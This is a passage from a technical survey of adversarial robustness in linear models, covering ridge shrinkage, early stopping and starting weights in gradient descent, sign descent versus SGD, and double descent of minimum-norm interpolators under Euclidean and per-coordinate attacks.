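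Ridge shrinkage can greatly reduce adversarial risk. With $\beta = 2$, $\delta = 0.5$, 10,000 inputs and a Euclidean budget of 0.1 (about 8% of a typical input's length), the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of about 1.99 against the true function. Always predicting zero gives 1.34, and ridge shrinkage of the true coefficients with $\mu = 0.01$ gives at most 0.10.

Dohmatob and Scetbon checked the power-law prediction in simulations with 10,000 inputs, fitting least squares to samples of increasing size. As $n$ grew, the adversarial risk of the fit approached that of the true coefficients, which was close to optimal for $\delta > 1$ but far above the optimum for $\delta \le 1$. In the latter case, more data only brought the fit closer to coefficients that were themselves sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

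In other experiments the true model failed even though the inputs had equal variance in every direction. One used 400 inputs, true coefficients $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ and per-coordinate attacks. The many small coefficients contribute little to prediction, but their absolute values add up. At a budget of 0.1, the adversarial risk of the true coefficients, measured against the true function, is about 0.43. Keeping only the first ten coefficients lowers it to 0.32. Two further experiments, with variance 1/400 in every direction, are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The true coefficients fail against attacks that are small compared with the inputs, but at large enough budgets the robust alternative is little better than always predicting zero.

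Dohmatob and Scetbon also roughly estimate $\delta$ for real images. Using exponents that other researchers had measured for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large set of nonlinear features, they get $\delta \approx 0.04$ for MNIST and $0.16$ for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Both are well below 1, so the theory predicts an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. This is suggestive at best, because the calculation assumes Gaussian features and an attacker who perturbs them directly, while a real attacker can only change pixels.

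Experiments that attack the pixels directly give less consistent results. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) varied the penalty in kernel ridge regression on four image collections. Stronger penalties improved accuracy under larger attacks on Fashion-MNIST and two collections of handwritten characters, but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. No single penalty was best across datasets and attack strengths. The theory suggests that the best penalty should depend on attack strength. The inconsistent benefit on SVHN may be related to units, as in the whitening experiment, because the penalty measures length in feature space and the attacker's budget measures it in pixels.

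## How starting weights and stopping time shape the solution of gradient descent

Least squares and ridge regression have closed formulas, so their solutions don't depend on how a computer calculates them. People fit large models by gradient descent, which starts from some initial coefficients and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the training error. They usually stop before the coefficients have settled, so the result depends on the starting coefficients and the stopping time. These two choices matter little in high-variance directions, where the coefficients settle quickly, but they can almost completely determine the coefficients in low-variance directions.

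### The path of each coefficient

Suppose first that the training set is so large that sample averages equal population averages. The gradient of half the standard risk is then $\Sigma(w - w^*)$. As the step size shrinks towards zero, gradient descent turns into a differential equation called gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\Sigma\,(w - w^*) .$$

Along the principal directions the equation splits into $d$ separate ones, $dw_i/dt = -\lambda_i (w_i - w^*_i)$, with the solution

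$$w_i(t) = w^*_i + e^{-\lambda_i t}\big(w_i(0) - w^*_i\big) .$$

The error in each coefficient decays exponentially, at a rate equal to the input variance $\lambda_i$ along its direction. Removing 99% of the initial error takes time $t = \ln(100)/\lambda_i \approx 4.6/\lambda_i$, which is about 4.6 for a direction of variance 1 and about 46,000 for one of variance 0.0001. If the variance is zero, the coefficient keeps its starting value.

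Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size. A larger step size can reduce the number of steps only so far, because gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. With a largest variance of 1, the slow coefficient needs at least 23,000 steps.

On a finite training set, each step is a combination of the training inputs, so the part of $w$ perpendicular to all of them stays where it started. If there are more coefficients than examples, the rest of $w$ converges to the one combination of training inputs that fits every label, which is the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w_0$. So

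$$\lim_{t\to\infty} w(t) = \hat w_0 + P\,w(0),$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions with no variation in the sample. From a zero start the second term vanishes and gradient descent ends at $\hat w_0$. From any other start, the squared length of the solution is $\|\hat w_0\|_2^2 + \|P w(0)\|_2^2$, and the training data cannot reduce the second part.

Weight decay can. This is the usual name for a ridge penalty applied during gradient descent, and it adds a pull of $-\mu w_i$ to each equation. The coefficients then head for the ridge solution whatever the start:

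$$w_i(t) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu} w^*_i + e^{-(\lambda_i+\mu)t}\Big(w_i(0) - \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu} w^*_i\Big) .$$

In an unseen direction, the weight at time $t$ is $e^{-\mu t} w_i(0)$. With $\mu = 0.01$, 99% of the starting weight is gone by $t = 460$. With $\mu = 0.0001$, this takes until $t = 46{,}000$, so a penalty weak enough to barely change the useful coefficients may also barely reduce most of the starting weights. Starting from zero avoids this problem and has no drawback, at least in linear regression.

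### Random starting weights

Neural networks usually start from small random weights, which are harmless individually but can have a large combined effect when there are many of them. Suppose the training inputs are always zero in 10,000 coordinates, and each corresponding starting weight is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01. These weights have a Euclidean norm of about 1, and their absolute values add up to about 80. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.01 can therefore move the prediction by about 0.8 through these coordinates alone. If the Euclidean norm of the whole change is limited to 0.01 instead, the attacker can move the prediction by about 0.01 through them.

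The theorem of Suggala and colleagues mentioned earlier depends on this sum of absolute values. It shows that after training from a random start, an attacker can fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs. The data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centered at $+w^*$ and $-w^*$, with variance only in the $k$ coordinates where $w^*$ is nonzero. The classifier returns the sign of the score $x^\top w$, and gradient descent fits it by minimizing a smooth convex stand-in for the error rate.

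In the proof, all inputs are zero in the other $d - k$ coordinates, so gradient descent leaves the weights there at their starting values, $\alpha$. An attacker who changes only those coordinates can lower the score of a positive example by $\varepsilon\|\alpha\|_1$, where $\|\alpha\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of those weights. The true rule ignores those coordinates, so the correct label stays the same and the attack counts even under the paper's strict definition. The attack succeeds whenever the original score lies between 0 and $\varepsilon\|\alpha\|_1$.

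Suppose the other weights have reached $w^*$ and the variance within each class is 1. The score of a positive example is Gaussian with mean $\|w^*\|_2^2$ and standard deviation $\|w^*\|_2$. The proof uses $\|\alpha\|_1 = \sqrt{d-k}$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 2\|w^*\|_2^2/\sqrt{d-k}$, so the vulnerable range runs from zero to twice the mean. For $\|w^*\|_2 = 2$, about 95.4% of scores fall in that range.

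The theorem and its proof use different scales for the starting weights. The theorem gives them a covariance of $1/\sqrt{d-k}$ times the identity matrix. With 10,000 unused coordinates, that is a standard deviation of 0.1, a Euclidean norm of 10 and an absolute sum of about 800. The proof assumes a Euclidean norm of order 1 and an absolute sum of 100, which fits a variance of $1/(d-k)$, or a standard deviation of 0.01. Most likely the theorem gives the standard deviation where it should give the variance. The result still holds, since larger leftover weights only make the attack easier.

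The constants in the proof are slightly optimistic. At the proof's scale, the sum of absolute values is about $0.8\sqrt{d-k}$ rather than $\sqrt{d-k}$, which lowers the success rate at $\|w^*\|_2 = 2$ from 95% to 86%. With logistic loss, the most common surrogate, the trained weights converge to $2w^*$, which doubles the budget the attacker needs. Neither correction changes the order $1/\sqrt{d-k}$. The theorem also gives the standard error as zero, but the two classes overlap, so this can only mean zero excess over the best possible error (2.3% when $\|w^*\|_2 = 2$).

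With $\|w^*\|_2 = 2$ and 10,000 unused coordinates, the attack's budget is only 0.08 per coordinate, but its Euclidean length is 8, twice the distance between the centers of the two classes. An attacker limited by Euclidean length would gain little from the leftover weights, which bring the decision boundary from 2.0 to about 1.8 units away from the center of a class. The theorem therefore matters mainly for attackers who can change every coordinate slightly.

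Suggala and colleagues conclude that robustness requires adversarial training. That seems too strong for this example, because gradient descent from zero would keep the weights on the unused coordinates at zero, leaving an attacker nothing to exploit there. Leftover starting weights also matter less when the classes are perfectly separable, because under logistic loss the useful weights then grow without limit and become much larger than the leftover ones. For this reason, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that in two-layer ReLU networks on low-dimensional data, starting weights matter only while training is unfinished.

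### Stopping early from a zero start

Gradient flow started at zero recovers a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$ of each true coefficient by time $t$. Stopping early therefore leaves the coefficients along low-variance directions close to zero. This closely resembles ridge regression with penalty $\mu = 1/t$, which keeps a fraction $\lambda_i t/(1+\lambda_i t)$ of each coefficient.

Scetbon and Dohmatob turn the resemblance into a guarantee for Gaussian inputs and Euclidean attacks. They use two inequalities that hold for every $x \ge 0$:

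$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x} .$$

With $x = \lambda_i t$, the first inequality implies that every stopped coefficient is at least as close to the truth as its ridge counterpart, so the standard risk is no higher. The second implies that every stopped coefficient is at most 1.2985 times as large as the ridge one. The stopped predictor's adversarial risk is therefore no higher than ridge's under an attack budget 1.2985 times as large, and multiplying the budget by $c \ge 1$ multiplies adversarial risk by at most $c^2$. Since the best predictor against Euclidean attacks is a ridge solution, stopping at $t = 1/\mu$ for the optimal $\mu$ gives an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the best possible. Gradient flow matches the optimum exactly in the limit $t \to \infty$ when the budget is small enough that $w^*$ is optimal, and at $t = 0$ when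 the budget is large enough that predicting zero is optimal.

In practice the gap can be much smaller. Take the two-direction example with variances 1 and 0.0001, true coefficients $(1,1)$ and a budget of 0.1, with errors measured against the true function:

| Stopping time | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.0001 | 0.135 | 0.177 |
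| 10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0117 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 0.00008 | 0.0116 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.00001 | 0.0147 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 0.0200 |

The best stopping time is about 860, which gives an adversarial risk within 0.1% of the optimum. A wide range of stopping times works nearly as well, because the two coefficients converge on very different timescales.

These results all depend on starting the weights at zero. If the second coefficient starts at 3 instead, it is still about 2.8 at $t = 860$, so stopping then leaves the predictor still sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

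The guarantee assumes unlimited data, but early stopping also limits the effect of label noise. The noise variance of a coefficient at time $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_i}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\big)^2 ,$$

which is never more than about $0.41\,\sigma^2 t/n$, however flat the direction. The cap for ridge with $\mu = 1/t$ is $0.25\,\sigma^2 t/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $t = 100$, the noise in the flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of the 3.16 it has under least squares.

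The stopping time is harder to choose than it appears from the theorem, because the best one depends on $w^*$ and $\Sigma$. The usual practice is to stop when error on held-out data stops improving, but this would give almost no guidance with a thousand noisy examples from the two-direction problem. Standard risk changes by less than 0.001 between $t = 10$ and the end of training, while the label noise has variance 1. Adversarial risk rises by about 70% over the same period, even in the noise-free case of the table.

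### When some directions are cheaper to attack

Early stopping works against Euclidean attacks because gradient descent fits the low-variance coefficients last, and these coefficients improve accuracy the least relative to the adversarial risk they add. If the size of the attacker's perturbation is measured differently, the coefficients fitted last may no longer be the ones with the worst tradeoff.

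Scetbon and Dohmatob show this with two inputs of variance 1 and an attacker whose perturbation must satisfy

$$\frac{\Delta_1^2}{m} + m\,\Delta_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

For $m = 100$, the attacker can move the first input by $10\varepsilon$ but the second by only $\varepsilon/10$. The dual norm is $\sqrt{m w_1^2 + w_2^2/m}$, so weight on the first input makes the predictor far more vulnerable than equal weight on the second. The true coefficients are $w^* = (1/\sqrt m,\, 1)$, which is $(0.1, 1)$ for this $m$.

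The variances are equal, so gradient flow from zero moves in a straight line towards $w^*$, and both coefficients are always the same fraction of their final values. At a budget of 0.5, no stopping time brings the adversarial risk below 0.25. But the first input contributes only 1% of the signal, and dropping it, with $w = (0, 1)$, gives an adversarial risk of 0.020. At $m = 10{,}000$, the risk is 0.25 with early stopping and 0.0002 without the first input, and the ratio keeps growing with $m$.

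They propose changing the units before training so that the attack becomes Euclidean. Here that means dividing the first input by $\sqrt m$ and multiplying the second by $\sqrt m$. For $m = 100$, the variances become 0.01 and 100, so the useful coefficient converges 10,000 times as fast as the dangerous one. At $t = 1$, the first coefficient has reached only 1% of its final value, while the second has reached all of it. The factor of 1.6862 then applies again. Rescaling the inputs amounts to giving each feature its own learning rate.

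For per-coordinate attacks, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that ordinary gradient descent can again be arbitrarily far from optimal, even when all inputs have equal variance. If the inputs are uncorrelated, gradient descent with some set of learning rates comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. But the proof constructs those rates from the robust solution itself, so it doesn't help find them.

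Rescaling can also remove protection, as whitening does in ridge regression. On whitened inputs, early stopping shrinks all coefficients by the same factor. In the example with coefficients $(1,1)$, uniform shrinkage cannot bring the adversarial risk below 0.0200, while early stopping in the original units reaches 0.0116. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a high-dimensional version of this result. They assume that the variances fall like $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, the true coefficients are independent standard Gaussians and the budget is $1/\sqrt d$. As $d$ grows, the best possible adversarial risk goes to zero roughly like $d^{-(1-1/\beta)}$, but the risk under uniform shrinkage stays above a positive constant.

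### When a classifier needs the low-variance features

In the cases so far, slow progress in low-variance directions has been either harmless or useful, provided the weights start at zero. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that in classification it can cause adversarial vulnerability. Their example is a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length is enough to separate most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, and for those the classifier has to check for a beak.

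In their model, each class fills a box. The boxes overlap in the high-variance features and not in the low-variance ones, so a perfect classifier must use the latter. Let $\lambda_{\text{high}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ be the variances within each class. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, they give the number of steps needed to bring the coefficients within a distance $\delta$ of their optimal values as of order

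$$\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ for high-variance features}, \qquad \frac{\lambda_{\text{high}}}{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta} \ \text{ for low-variance features.}$$

The reason is much the same as in gradient flow. High-variance features limit the step size, and at that step size the low-variance coefficients barely move. A second theorem shows that the training loss falls quickly to a level set by the overlap between the classes in the high-variance features, and only slowly below that. If the overlap is small, the loss can be close to zero long before the low-variance coefficients have converged.

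A small example shows why this makes a classifier fragile. Let the high-variance feature lie between −1 and 3 for the positive class and between −3 and 1 for the negative class, and let the low-variance feature equal 0.05 for the positive class and −0.05 for the negative class. A classifier with weights $(a, b)$ classifies every point correctly when $b$ exceeds $20a$. At $b = 22a$, the nearest points are only 0.0045 from the decision boundary. The largest possible distance is 0.05, which the classifier approaches only as the weight on the high-variance feature becomes negligible.

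Stopping gradient descent while a low-variance coefficient is still near zero has opposite effects in regression and classification. In regression, the small coefficient makes predictions less sensitive to an attacker's changes to that feature. A classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, and too little weight on the low-variance feature tilts the boundary in the gap between the classes, bringing it close to the data, so a smaller perturbation can change the predicted class.

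How fast gradient descent learns a feature depends on the feature's total variance, which includes the distance between the class averages. Haldar and colleagues count only the variance within each class, so their theorem needs a qualification. A beak coded as +1 for birds and −1 for insects has no variance within either class, but its total variance is about 1, so gradient descent would learn it quickly. Their argument works for features like the one in the small example, where the gap between the classes is also narrow.

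Their experiments trained convolutional networks on ordinary images for far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the training data), but accuracy under attack kept rising for much of the 1,000-epoch run. It rose faster when they added a second-order method, which uses estimates of the curvature to take longer steps in flat directions. With that method, the networks reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier result they cite for ordinary training on MNIST was 3.5%. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60% under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel, compared with published figures of 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training.

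These numbers are surprisingly good, but they may overstate robustness because the attack followed the gradient of the loss. A network trained until its loss is almost zero can have gradients so small that such an attack fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Attacks that do not rely on the loss gradient would help check this. The improvement also disappeared in networks with batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales internal signals during training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to training favoring a different solution among the possible ones, which would mean that slow convergence is at most part of the explanation.

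Their advice to use second-order methods would backfire in the regression problem. Newton's method, the standard example, divides out the variances, so its continuous version follows $w(t) = (1 - e^{-t})w^*$ from a zero start. It shrinks every direction equally, as gradient descent does on whitened inputs, so early stopping no longer gives the same protection. Whether faster learning in flat directions helps depends on what those directions contain and on whether the task is regression or classification.

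### Optimizers that move unseen coefficients

Many networks are trained with adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp, which give each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, study the effect of these methods on linear regression when some input directions have no variance. They analyze a simplified version called sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

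Plain gradient descent never changes the coefficient along a direction that is absent from the training inputs. Sign descent can, because replacing each gradient entry with its sign changes the direction of the step, and the new direction need not be a combination of the training inputs. The paper's example uses three-pixel inputs that mix three patterns: a flat one proportional to $(1,1,1)$, a slope proportional to $(1,0,-1)$ and a ripple proportional to $(1,-2,1)$. The variances along them are 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, so the ripple never occurs in the data. The true coefficients are 5, 10 and 0, and the weights start close to zero.

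At first the gradients of all three pixel weights have the same sign, so every step is along $(1,1,1)$ and changes only the flat coefficient. Once that coefficient's error has fallen from 5 to about 3, the gradient at the third pixel changes sign and the steps turn to $(1,1,-1)$. This vector has a component along the ripple, so the ripple coefficient starts to grow, with no effect on the training error. It grows until the flat coefficient has converged. After that, successive steps move it back and forth by equal amounts, so it does not return to zero. It starts at 0.02 and, by direct calculation, ends at about 4.3 in absolute value.

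In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, sign descent ended with 1.146 times the adversarial risk of gradient descent, at nearly the same standard risk. The difference is modest, but the mechanism matters because starting the weights at zero does not prevent it. The mechanism requires an unseen direction that mixes several pixels, because a pixel that is blank in every image has a gradient of exactly zero, so sign descent does not change its weight.

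Faster learning is thus a drawback for Ma and colleagues but a benefit for Haldar and colleagues. They differ on whether the low-variance directions carry information that the model needs. Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that many such directions in images do not. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, choosing those with high frequency or little energy, accuracy on unmodified test images stayed high. They then added noise to test images one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band did similar damage regardless of the optimizer. Noise in the higher bands had little effect on networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, but it could badly degrade networks trained with Adam or RMSProp.

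In a comparison on seven image collections, stochastic gradient descent and two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp, had similar standard accuracy. On every collection, stochastic gradient descent had the highest accuracy averaged over random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack, exceeding the better adaptive method by 3.5 to 16.4 percentage points. On MNIST, this average was 78.0% for stochastic gradient descent, 65.6% for Adam and 63.5% for RMSProp.

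To connect this with coefficient size in the linear model, Ma and colleagues computed an upper bound on how fast each network's output can change with its input. The bound was lowest for stochastic gradient descent on all seven datasets, but differences in the bound did not closely match the size of the robustness gap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the three bounds were within 4% of one another, while stochastic gradient descent led in robustness by 8 to 10 points. Such bounds are loose, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the linear mechanism explains the difference between the networks.

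## How adding input dimensions changes the minimum-norm solution

A training sample can have low-variance directions by chance, even if every direction has the same variance in the population. When there are about as many inputs as examples, some combination of inputs barely varies across the training set. Ribeiro and Schön work out how this affects adversarial risk as the number of inputs $d$ grows and the number of examples $n$ stays fixed.

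### The projection and the noise

Their split of the minimum-norm solution into a noiseless part and a noise part gives its squared length, averaged over the label noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat w\|_2^2 = \|\Phi w^*\|_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i:\,\hat\lambda_i>0}\frac{1}{\hat\lambda_i} .$$

Here $\Phi$ projects onto the span of the training inputs.

When the features are independent with variance 1 and $d \le n$, the training inputs span the whole space, so $\Phi w^* = w^*$. When $d > n$, they span only an $n$-dimensional subspace. For Gaussian inputs, this subspace has a random orientation, so the projection of $w^*$ onto it has, on average, a fraction $n/d = 1/\gamma$ of the squared length of $w^*$.

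The size of the noise part depends on the sample eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives their distribution when $n$ and $d$ are large: the nonzero ones lie between $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. The average of $1/\hat\lambda_i$ over them is $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma < 1$ and $1/(\gamma-1)$ when $\gamma > 1$. There are $d$ nonzero eigenvalues in the first case and $n$ in the second. Putting this together gives the limits that Hastie and colleagues derived for the squared norm,

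$$\|\hat w\|_2^2 \to \begin{cases} \|w^*\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\|w^*\|_2^2}{\gamma} + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1, \end{cases}$$

and for standard risk, here with the label noise counted,

$$R(\hat w) \to \begin{cases} \sigma^2 + \sigma^2\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1,\\[2ex] \sigma^2 + \|w^*\|_2^2\Big(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\Big) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1. \end{cases}$$

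The term $\|w^*\|_2^2(1-1/\gamma)$ is the part of the true relation that lies outside the span of the data, which the minimum-norm rule misses. With $\|w^*\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ the limits are:

| $\gamma = d/n$ | Smallest nonzero sample eigenvalue | Squared norm of $\hat w$ | Standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
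| 10 | 4.7 | 0.21 | 2.01 |

### Why there is a peak at $d = n$

The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance is near $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$, which approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the lowest sample variance along any direction is about 0.0026, although the true variance there is 1. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, label noise gives the coefficient along that direction a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with 0.03 along a direction with sample variance 1.

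The problem disappears far from the peak on either side. When there are many more examples than input dimensions, the sample covers every direction well. In the opposite case, the training inputs are long vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the fit can match each label almost separately and with small coefficients. This geometry also explains why the smallest nonzero eigenvalue at $\gamma = 10$ is 4.7, well above the true variance.

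McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, also uses the smallest singular value of the data matrix to explain where the peak occurs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains the peak in the same way for random-feature and kernel models. Without label noise ($\sigma^2 = 0$) there is no peak, and the squared norm stays at $\|w^*\|_2^2$ up to $\gamma = 1$ and then falls. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) attributes the peak at $n = d$ solely to fitting the noise in the labels. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak, as *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) notes in its review of earlier work.

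The population varies along these accidental flat directions, unlike the truly flat ones in earlier sections, so a spurious coefficient there contributes to ordinary test error. Below $\gamma = 1$, noise adds exactly the same amount to standard risk as to the squared norm.

This link does not hold when the features are correlated. Ribeiro and Schön also consider the case where every pair of features has correlation $\rho$, so that all directions except one have variance $1-\rho$. For $\gamma > 1$ and $w^*$ in a random direction, noise still adds $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ to standard risk but now adds $\sigma^2/((\gamma-1)(1-\rho))$ to the squared norm. With $\gamma = 2$, $\rho = 0.99$ and $\|w^*\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, standard risk is about 2.0 and the squared norm is about 100, compared with 2.5 and 1.5 for uncorrelated features.

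### More features help against Euclidean attacks

Adversarial risk is within a factor of two of $R(\hat w) + \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_*^2$, so for Euclidean attacks the two limits above imply that it has a peak and a second descent.

Hastie and colleagues explain the descent by the extra freedom that new columns give the fit, and this explanation is easy to turn into a proof. If a coefficient vector fits the training labels with $d$ inputs, appending a zero gives a vector of the same norm that fits them with $d+1$ inputs. So adding an input for the same examples can't increase the norm of the minimum-norm solution.

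Ribeiro and Schön prove a finite-sample version. It assumes that inputs and noise have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that the input distribution looks the same from every direction. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-ct^2n}$,

$$\|\hat w\|_2 \le (1+t)\left(\frac{\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt\gamma} + \frac{\sigma}{C\sqrt\gamma - 1}\right),$$

where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants. The first term comes from the length of a random projection and the second from a bound on the smallest sample eigenvalue. Once $\gamma$ is large, both shrink like $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

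Standard risk and adversarial risk can then move in opposite directions. In one of their examples, $\|w^*\|_2^2 = 2$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the budget is 2. Hastie and colleagues place the local minimum of standard risk at $\gamma = s/(s-1)$, with $s = \|w^*\|_2/\sigma$, which is about 3.4 here. As $\gamma$ increases from there to 10, standard risk rises slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91, while adversarial risk, by the Gaussian formula, falls from 12.2 to 7.2. Adversarial risk is higher still with few features, at 14.4 when $\gamma = 0.1$.

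This is a weaker recommendation for large models than it sounds. As $\gamma$ grows with $\|w^*\|_2$ fixed, the minimum-norm solution shrinks towards zero, and always predicting zero has a risk of 3 in this example, whatever the budget. Substituting the limits into the lower bound gives, for $\gamma > 1$,

$$R + \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 + \|w^*\|_2^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon^2-1)\|w^*\|_2^2}{\gamma} + \frac{(1+\varepsilon^2)\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} .$$

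For any attack budget of at least 1, this risk exceeds $\sigma^2 + \|w^*\|_2^2$, the risk of predicting zero, at every $\gamma$. In this model, extra features make the predictor more robust to strong attacks only by making it respond less to all inputs.

The effect of adding features also depends on which attacks are allowed. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged. They find that in classification the effect of overparameterization depends on the error measure and on the regime. The regression example above behaves the same way. A consistent attack can only move the input perpendicular to $w^*$, so it can exploit only the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to $w^*$. As $\gamma$ rises from 0.1 to 10, unrestricted adversarial risk falls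 from 14.4 to 7.2, but the risk under consistent attacks rises from 2.7 to 7.0. With few features, most of the apparent fragility was the predictor responding correctly to changes in the true score.

The effect of adding dimensions also depends on the fitting rule. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes earlier results for adversarially trained estimators in which, under stronger attacks, the lowest adversarial risk no longer occurs in the overparameterized range.

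### Per-coordinate attacks and an unproved step

An attacker who may change every input by up to $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, where $\|\hat w\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The minimum-norm rule does not keep this sum small. Suppose the only training example has $d$ inputs, all equal to 1, and a label of 1. The minimum-norm solution gives each input the coefficient $1/d$. Its Euclidean norm is $1/\sqrt d$, which approaches zero as $d$ grows, but the absolute values of its coefficients always add up to 1. The attacker can therefore still change the prediction by $\varepsilon$, however large $d$ is, by shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction.

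For random data, Ribeiro and Schön start from the general inequality $\|\hat w\|_2 \le \|\hat w\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|_2$. Their simulations stay close to the upper end. To explain why, they look at the projection $\Phi w^*$. They prove that $\|\Phi w^*\|_1$ stays close to its mean, but leave the mean itself as a conjecture:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Phi w^*\|_1 = c\sqrt n\,\|w^*\|_2 , \qquad c \approx 0.8 ,$$

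with the constant estimated from simulations. If the conjecture holds, adding features at fixed $n$ leaves this sum where it was.

If a high-dimensional vector $\hat w$ points in a random direction, its coordinates behave like Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\|\hat w\|_2/\sqrt d$, so their absolute values add up to about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|_2$. The projection has length $\sqrt{n/d}\,\|w^*\|_2$, so the sum is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt n\,\|w^*\|_2$, and the constant is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$.

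The conjecture is false if read literally as a claim about every $w^*$ and every $d \ge n$. At $d = n$ the projection changes nothing, so a $w^*$ with a single nonzero coefficient of 1 has a sum of 1, not $0.8\sqrt n$. At $\gamma = 2$ the constant is about 0.56 for that $w^*$ and about 0.83 for one whose coefficients all have the same size. These differences fade as $\gamma$ grows.

The part that matters for robustness, growth of order $\sqrt n$, does hold. Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, prove a result that covers the whole minimum-norm solution, label noise included, at any fixed $\gamma > 1$. For features of equal variance, each fitted coefficient behaves like $w^*_i/\gamma$ plus Gaussian noise of variance

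$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{(\gamma-1)\|w^*\|_2^2}{\gamma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\right),$$

and the theorem applies to $\|\hat w\|_1/\sqrt d$ directly. It also allows unequal variances, provided they do not pile up near zero.

The first term in that noise is present even when the labels are exact. Suppose $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000$, the labels are exact, and the true relation uses one input with coefficient 1. The fit gives that input a coefficient of about 0.1 and the other 999 inputs small coefficients whose absolute values add up to about 7.6. An attacker who can change each input by up to a fixed amount can therefore move the prediction almost eight times as far as under the true coefficients.

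The next table compares the two attacks for $n = 100$, $\|w^*\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ and $w^*$ in a random direction. The values come from the limiting formulas and include label noise. The Euclidean budget is 1 and the per-coordinate budget is 0.1.

| $\gamma$ | Euclidean adversarial risk | Sum of absolute values | Per-coordinate adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
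| 0.9 | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 28 | 33 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 5.8 |

Both risks peak near $\gamma = 1$. Euclidean risk then falls towards 2, the risk of predicting zero, while per-coordinate risk levels off at nearly three times that value, far higher than with ten features. The choice of norm therefore matters even here, but neither risk grows without limit unless the units change.

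### Input scaling can reverse the conclusion

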